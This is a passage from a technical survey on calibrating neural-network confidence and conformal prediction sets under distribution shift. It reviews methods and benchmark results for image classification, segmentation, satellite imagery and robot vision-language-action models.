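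The proof assumes unlimited data and a density ratio $w$ that is a linear function of the features. If $w$ is not linear, the coverage may fall short by as much as the distance between $w$ and the closest linear function. In the example with 100 coordinates, that distance is about 90 if the features are the coordinates. The lower bound on coverage is then 0.9 − 90, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The case for the method on severe shifts therefore depends on experiments.

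In the main image experiment, a 50-layer ResNet had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope picture had received. The pictures came from separate laboratory experiments that differed in lighting and cell shape. Joshi and colleagues took each of 14 experiments in turn as the target and used labelled images from the other 13 for calibration. The table gives the average distance between the actual coverage and the intended 90%, in percentage points.

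| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 5.36 |
| Conformal prediction with estimated weights | 4.03 |
| Estimated weights combined with estimated score quantiles | 2.62 |
| Threshold learned without the density ratio | 1.56 |

Estimated weights removed only about a quarter of the error, while the new method removed about 70%. According to Joshi and colleagues, the new method's sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so the improvement didn't come from adding labels to every set. In a second experiment, they predicted crime rates for 1,994 American communities from 127 numbers each. They created four shifts by splitting the data by the share of a racial group in each community. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage was too low in two shifts and too high in the other two, and the new method's coverage stayed closer to the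 intended level.

The cell pictures are a fairly favourable case, since the calibration images came from 13 experiments of the same kind as the target. A classifier given only front views of doormats would not have such varied images.

### How coverage differs from calibrated confidence

A 90% coverage guarantee applies only to the average over all images. If a fifth of the images show odd angles, the guarantee holds even when the sets contain the true label for only half of those images, provided they contain it for every ordinary view (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). Calibration is stricter in one respect, because confidence has to match accuracy at each level of confidence.

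A set with a single label is therefore not a prediction with confidence 0.9. Suppose half of the images get one-label sets, of which 82% are right, and the other half get large sets, of which 98% contain the true label. Coverage is 90%, but an engineer who acts on the one-label sets will be wrong 18% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't give a probability for each label in a set. If a set contains "doormat" and "handkerchief", the engineer has to go back to the classifier's probabilities to see which is more likely, and those may still be miscalibrated.

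A guarantee for each individual image would solve this, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when the output is a number and the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length.

### Matching expected accuracy at each confidence

For calibrated confidence, making the whole source distribution resemble the target is more than an engineer needs, as the earlier fog example showed. Dong and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, a classifier's accuracy at a given confidence is the same on source and target if and only if

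$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[P(\text{right} \mid x) \,\big|\, \hat{p}\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[P(\text{right} \mid x) \,\big|\, \hat{p}\,\big]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence. The two groups of images only have to be equally difficult on average. Dong and colleagues give an example with inputs that are single numbers, centred on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The classifier's confidence and the true probabilities are both symmetric around zero, so the shift merely swaps left and right, and the calibration error stays the same.

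They add the condition to the network's usual training objective as a penalty. They train an extra output layer on labelled source images to estimate how likely the network is to be right on each image. They then group images by confidence and penalise the gap between the average estimates for source and target images in each group. The method needs no density ratio, but it requires retraining the network, so it is not a post-hoc calibrator.

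The table gives the ECE in percent. In each row, the network was trained with labelled images from other domains, such as photographs when the target was sketches. The importance-weighting method is TransCal, and the blending method is PseudoCal, which blends target images to make artificial calibration images. The last column uses target labels.

| Target and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | Blended target images | Expectation consistency | Target labels |
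|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Paintings, ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 31.9 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Cartoons, ResNet-50 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, ResNet-152 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Importance weighting was inconsistent, roughly halving the error on paintings but doing nothing for cartoons. The new method had the lowest ECE of the methods that don't use target labels in all five rows, though its lead over blended images was small except on house numbers. It changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, in either direction. Some of these networks were extremely overconfident without any correction, so there was a lot of room for improvement. An ECE of 13% to 22% on sketches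 and house numbers is still too high for an engineer to rely on the networks' confidence.

The remaining error probably comes from the extra output layer, which is trained only on source labels. If it is as overconfident about misclassified target images as the network is, the two averages can match while the accuracies differ. The proof uses the true probabilities, and unlabelled images cannot show whether the estimates are correct.

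### Temperatures for single pixels

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Fog or darkness may affect one part of a street scene and leave another part clear, so a single temperature fits the whole image poorly. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small second network to predict a temperature for every pixel from the image and the logits.

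Their method builds on self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on unlabelled target images. A hard pseudo-label treats the most probable class as if it were the true one, while a soft pseudo-label keeps all the probabilities. The method adjusts the temperatures until soft labels train the network as well as possible:

1. Divide the logits by the current temperatures to get soft labels for source and target images.
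2. Train a temporary copy of the network on these soft labels for one step.
3. Test the copy on images that combine regions from the source and the target, using true labels for the source regions and hard pseudo-labels for the target regions.
4. Change the temperatures in the direction that would have lowered the copy's error, then train the real network.

The argument for this is that perfectly calibrated soft labels give the same average training penalty as hard labels. That is true of hard labels drawn at random from the correct probabilities, but a pseudo-label is always the most probable class. A pixel with a 0.6 probability of being road and 0.4 of being pavement always gets the hard pseudo-label "road", so the two kinds of label differ even under perfect calibration. One of the paper's results also doesn't fit the argument well. Training on uncorrected soft labels instead of hard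 ones worsened a network's segmentation but lowered its ECE from 12.6% to 8.6%.

Even so, the measured improvements are substantial. The next table gives the ECE in percent, with all classes weighted equally.

| Source and target | No correction | Temperature from source labels | Blended target images | Temperature for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, clear weather to fog, night, rain and snow | 18.9 | 15.7 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
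| Street scenes, video game to real photographs | 10.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Electron microscope images, fly tissue to mouse tissue | 21.7 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 5.2 |

Of the three shifts, the change of weather is closest to the lighting changes an outdoor camera encounters, and the method removed a little under half of the error on it. Segmentation also improved slightly on the other two. The hard pseudo-labels remain a weak point. If the network confidently mistakes a dark pavement for road, step 3 favours temperatures that support the mistake.

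### Updating the sets as labels arrive

Some systems learn the correct label soon after each prediction. A robot, for example, finds out whether it has picked up the right object. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, uses this feedback to adjust the sets continually. It replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

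Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.05, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.005. The changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss.

Adding up the changes over $T$ predictions shows that the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $|\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1| / (\gamma T)$. Since $\alpha_t$ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1 (below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss), this difference shrinks as $T$ grows. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the miss rate after 1,000 predictions is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. The result holds for any sequence of images and labels, including those with concept shifts or wholly new viewpoints.

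However, the guarantee applies only to the average over a long period. For a stretch of 50 images, such as a short drive through a tunnel, the same calculation allows a miss rate as high as 54%. The rule reacts to misses, so the sets are least reliable just after a sudden change. A system could also meet the guarantee by returning every label for nine inputs out of ten and an empty set for the tenth.

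## How the calibration methods compare on real shifts

Most results so far come from the developers of each method, who chose their own networks and test images. Independent comparisons test many methods on the same shifts. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison, found that calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling often failed even under moderate shift. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under shift.

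Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the best networks of the time were more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors, and that shifts harmed their calibration less. Many of these networks were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

### Networks that start out underconfident

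*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet networks (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the vision transformer. The newer networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that the networks they tested were overconfident.

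This underconfidence helped under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs collected later by ImageNet's original procedure, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which partly offsets a network's initial underconfidence.

Temperature scaling can undo this. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives every familiar image the same confidence and every shifted image another:

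| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Shifted | 70% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The temperature that calibrates the classifier on the familiar images is below 1, so it raises confidence on every image. The classifier was almost perfectly calibrated on the shifted images before scaling, and scaling makes it overconfident on them by 0.07.

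Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. At the two highest strengths of image corruption, temperature scaling left its ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than no correction at all, and it did harm even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, scaling helped on ImageNet-V2 and did harm on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. For the ResNet and the older vision transformer, it helped on both sets. Even so, the newer networks still had the lower ECE after scaling. (ImageNet-A is an unfair test of the ResNet, since the selection guarantees that its confidence there looks bad.)

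The advantage may not extend to specialised images. Hekler and colleagues also further trained (fine-tuned) four of the networks on photographs of skin lesions. When they corrupted the photographs, ECE rose together with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes mainly from training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from the networks' design. They did not vary the training separately, so the exact cause remains unknown.

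### Eight tasks and 420 networks

The broadest comparison of methods on real shifts is that of Roschewitz and colleagues. They used eight classification tasks:

| Images | Classes | What differs in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Subtypes |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | Subtypes |
| Camera-trap photographs of wildlife | 182 | Places, share of each class |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanners |
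| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanners, patients, share of each class |
| Photographs of the retina | 5 | Equipment, patients, share of each class |
| Tissue under the microscope (Camelyon17) | 2 | Staining in other hospitals |
| Photographs of everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Style, such as clip art or sketches, and share of each class |

In four of the tasks the class proportions change along with the images, so these are not pure covariate shifts.

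For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks, such as CLIP, pretrained on broad collections of images. They trained each one with each of five objectives, which gave 420 networks in total, and combined these with ten post-hoc calibrators.

The five objectives differ in how strongly they push the network towards certainty. Ordinary training uses a target probability of 1 for the true label. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly and spreads the rest evenly over all classes. With ten classes and the smoothing strength used here, the targets are 0.955 for the true label and 0.005 for each of the others. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for spreading the probability out. The fourth objective combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation. The fifth, focal loss, gives little weight to images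 the network already classifies with high probability.

For networks trained from scratch without a post-hoc calibrator, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best. It had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone. Once the researchers added a post-hoc calibrator, however, no training objective was consistently better than another. An engineer who can calibrate after training therefore gains little from changing the loss.

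### Temperature scaling with unrelated images

The choice of calibration images mattered far more than the choice of calibrator. When Roschewitz and colleagues added images from the Textures dataset to the calibration set, every calibrator did better under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like photographs of surface patterns. They found no significant differences between the calibrators once all of them had the textures. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent, and it did at least as well as the energy-based method for which Kim and Kwon had introduced such images.

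To fit a temperature to an image that belongs to no class, engineers give it the same target probability for every class. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image logits of 4 and 0 and is right on 95% of ordinary images. Its raw confidence is 0.98. Temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 ordinary images lowers this to 0.95. Adding 100 texture images that belong to neither class, each with a target of 0.5 per class, lowers the corrected confidence to the average target, (1,000 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,100 = 0.91. On shifted images with the same logits and an accuracy of 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11, but on ordinary images it grows from 0 to 0.04.

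Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. Calibrators with textures had much lower errors under shift, but sometimes substantially higher errors on familiar data. The best number of textures depended on the task. The researchers chose about 10% of the size of the calibration set, because for most calibrators and tasks no other amount they tried was better on both familiar and shifted images. They needed the shifted test sets to see this, and an engineer would not have those before deployment, so the results for textures may be slightly optimistic.

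Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to an input's distance from the training data, helped considerably on mammograms, but it made two calibrators worse on the tissue images and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. These results are much weaker than those its developers reported on corrupted ImageNet images.

### Pretraining and ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator was used. After a further experiment with models of different sizes, they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than size. Calibration still mattered for these models, and temperature scaling with textures gave the lowest ECE, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

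Ensembles of three randomly chosen networks were also better calibrated than their members, probably because the members disagree more often on unfamiliar images. If the three networks' probabilities for a class are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, the ensemble's confidence is their average, 0.75. If all three are 0.95, it stays at 0.95. An ensemble can therefore lower confidence on difficult images without lowering it on easy ones. Temperature scaling cannot do this when a difficult image and an easy one have the same logits.

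Calibrating each network before averaging gave better results under shift, while calibrating the finished ensemble gave better results on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. This is presumably because averaging makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, so a temperature fitted afterward raises its confidence and removes some of the protection that averaging gives under shift.

Textures often made the calibration of ensembles worse. ECE under shift rose on the retina photographs, mammograms and tissue images, and calibration on familiar data worsened even more. This fits the same explanation, since averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence and no further reduction is needed. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member.

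Running three networks takes three times the computation for every prediction. For a drone or phone that can run only one network, temperature scaling with textures is the better-supported option.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result for satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained only a final linear layer on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Some encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on ordinary photographs. The team then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets, at five levels of severity.

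On clear images, the satellite encoders and the encoders trained on ordinary photographs both had an accuracy of about 84% and an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the photograph encoders. Temperature scaling did not reduce ECE in either group. After scaling, it was 0.403 for the satellite encoders and 0.251 for the photograph encoders.

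Calibration on clear images barely predicted calibration under cloud. The two rankings of the encoders had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, which means that the encoder with better calibration on clear images also had better calibration under cloud in only about 54% of pairs. Choosing the best-calibrated encoder on clean test data is therefore close to choosing at random with respect to calibration under cloud.

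Ensembles helped only in some cases here. For one encoder, the ensemble reduced the ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud and increased it by 0.027 at the highest. These ensembles were weak because their five members were linear layers on the same frozen encoder. If a cloud makes the encoder produce the features of a lake, all five members receive those features and will mostly agree on the wrong label. Roschewitz and colleagues instead combined whole networks.

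Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a probability distribution over many possible functions from features to classes rather than a single function. This roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at a similar accuracy, but tripled the ECE on clear images from 0.036 to 0.108. If it halves an error of 0.40 under heavy cloud, the error falls by 0.20 on those images and rises by 0.07 on clear ones, so the average error falls only where more than about a quarter of the images are heavily clouded.

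Pretraining on satellite images did not protect encoders against cloud, and the encoders pretrained this way became more overconfident than the others under all three corruptions. Their features changed less when the images were corrupted, but lost just as much information about the class. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the final layer therefore lacks the signal it needs to lower its confidence. They call this a hypothesis because the two groups of encoders also differ in design, size and training procedure, and because one satellite encoder with equally stable features was the least overconfident of all. If the hypothesis is right, calibrators that rely on distance in feature space would also work poorly with such encoders.

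The clouds are simulated, so the study doesn't measure a real shift. The heaviest ones cover the whole image, so some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable.

### When temperature scaling helps

Differences in the networks' calibration on familiar images explain most of the apparent disagreement among these studies about ordinary temperature scaling. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the case in which it worked well, a ResNet-50 trained on three of the four picture styles in Office-Home and tested on the fourth.

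| Network | State on familiar images | Shift | Change in ECE from temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on Office-Home | Overconfident (ECE 18.6%) | New picture style | −21.3 points, to 15.1% |
| Encoders pretrained on satellite images | Nearly calibrated (ECE 3.4%) | Simulated cloud, middle level | +0.3 points, to 40.3% |
| EVA on ImageNet | Underconfident | Strongest corruptions | +3.4 points |

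A temperature fitted on familiar images corrects the network's calibration error on those images. If the network is overconfident on them, the correction also removes some of its overconfidence under shift. If it is already well calibrated, the temperature stays near 1 and has little effect. If it is underconfident, the temperature raises its confidence, which is the wrong direction under shift. The temperature contains no information about the shift in any of these cases, and the 15.1% that remains on Office-Home is the part that the shift added.

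Engineers can quickly check the fitted temperature before deployment. If it is below 1, scaling will also raise confidence on shifted images, so an engineer who expects a shift may prefer to leave the network unscaled.

### Changing the training instead

Zhang and colleagues try to make the network itself less sensitive to shifts. They argue that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident because they rely on it as a shortcut. Their method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, removes fine detail from a random share of the training images in each round, much as strong JPEG compression does.

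Training on blurred images alone makes the network underconfident on sharp ones. The method therefore computes two gradients at each step, one for the main training loss, $g_{\text{main}}$, and one for the calibration error on unfiltered images, $g_{\text{cal}}$. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it replaces the main gradient with

$$g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{cal}}$$

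For example, if $g_{\text{main}} = (3, -2)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (0, 1)$, the dot product is −2 and the result is (3, 0). The network still learns along the first coordinate, but the part of the step that would have increased the calibration error on familiar images is gone, so for small steps that error doesn't rise.

The table gives the ECE in percent under shift. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The new method builds on dual focal loss, a training loss.

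| Test images | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | Mixup | Dual focal loss | Frequency-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 12.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Camera traps in new places | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Office-Home, new style | 36.5 | 15.1 | – | 22.9 | 20.4 |

The new method greatly improves calibration on corrupted images. On the tissue images, Mixup and dual focal loss do nearly as well, though in a second experiment in the same paper the new method's ECE is 1.1% rather than 2.4%. The camera-trap figure of 2.6% also comes from that second experiment, in which filtering without the gradient step did equally well. On Office-Home, temperature scaling after ordinary training beats the new method, and combining the two lowers the ECE only a little further, to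 13.9%.

Comparing methods on corrupted images can be badly misleading about how they handle real shifts. AugMix, another training method, uses random mixtures of distortions. With temperature scaling, its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 8.5%, slightly better than the frequency-aware method's, but on the tissue images its ECE was 17.0%, worse than ordinary training's.

The assumption about fine detail is reasonable for noise and perhaps for staining. There is less reason to expect the method to help with new viewpoints, because a doormat seen from a low angle has a different outline, and the filter does not remove that difference.

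### Robots that report their confidence

The robot models described earlier lost most of their success rate when the camera moved. A robot that reported low confidence then could stop and ask for help. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested whether the confidence of four such models, including OpenVLA and UniVLA, matches how often they complete a task.

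These models generate each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model generates words. OpenVLA uses seven tokens per movement, each setting one quantity, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. Before the first movement, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and use the result as the confidence that the whole task will succeed. They ran 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks.

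Two corrections reduced the error:

- **Rephrased instructions.** A language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The robot follows the original, but its confidence is the average over all 20. This lowered the ECE in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA.
- **A separate correction for each quantity.** The ECE of the seven quantities differed by a factor of up to two. Fitting Platt scaling to each of them before averaging lowered the ECE by up to almost 20% compared with one correction for all.

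Confidence was most informative about halfway through a task. In many cases it became less informative towards the end, because the token probabilities measure the model's confidence in its next movement. The model may assign high probability to the movements that bring the arm back even after the robot has knocked over the bottle.

Zollo and Zemel did not test these methods with changed cameras, lights or scenes. They ran all their trials in simulation, mostly under the conditions of the training data, and left lighting changes and distracting objects to future work. In Fei and colleagues' tests, moving the camera cut OpenVLA's success rate almost to zero. To stay calibrated, the model would have to lower its average confidence from about 0.77 to about 0.01. Rephrasing the instruction could contribute to that drop only if the new view also made the model more sensitive to wording.

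### Viewpoint, lighting and background

Hardly any of the comparisons isolate a change in background, lighting or camera angle, the three most common changes in camera images. A new place changes all three at once, and a new hospital brings a new scanner, new patients and new staff together. The next table lists the tests that come closest to isolating each change. A dash means that none of the studies described so far tested a calibration method on that change alone, though others may have.

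| Change | Method | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, moving, shearing or zooming a finished picture | Calibration on noisy images (Tomani and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Lower ECE on all four networks, at best 0.158 to 0.053 with temperature scaling |
| New camera position alone | – | – | – |
| Lighting alone | – | – | – |
| Background alone | – | – | – |
| Viewpoint and background, with uncontrolled lighting | Calibration on noisy images (Tomani and colleagues) | ObjectNet | Lower ECE with all five calibrators, on one network |
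| Lighting and surface texture | Calibration on translated renderings (Chenni and colleagues) | Spacecraft images | Undetected failures down from at most 43.5% to at most 3.3% |
| Lighting and weather | A temperature for each pixel (Li, Sun and colleagues) | Street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow | ECE 18.9% to 10.6% |
| Lighting and cell shape | A learned threshold for prediction sets (Joshi and colleagues) | Microscope images | Average distance from 90% coverage down from 5.4 to 1.6 points |
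| All three, through new places | Temperature scaling (Zhang and colleagues) | Camera traps | ECE 15.0% to 3.6% |
| All three, through new places | Frequency-aware training (Zhang and colleagues) | Camera traps | ECE 15.0% to 2.6% |
| All three, through new places | Unrelated images (Roschewitz and colleagues) | Camera traps | Lower ECE than the same calibrators without them |

The first row is the only test of a single kind of change. It covers only a small part of how images change when a camera moves, because editing an existing image doesn't show new sides of the object.

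Researchers could fill the empty rows with existing photographs and simulations. The OLATverse photographs vary the camera and the lamp separately, so one could fit a calibrator on some cameras and test it on others under the same light, or fit it on some lamps and test it on others with the same camera. For robots, the simulated tasks of Fei and colleagues change the camera, the light and the background one at a time, so researchers would only need to record the model's confidence in each trial along with whether it succeeded.
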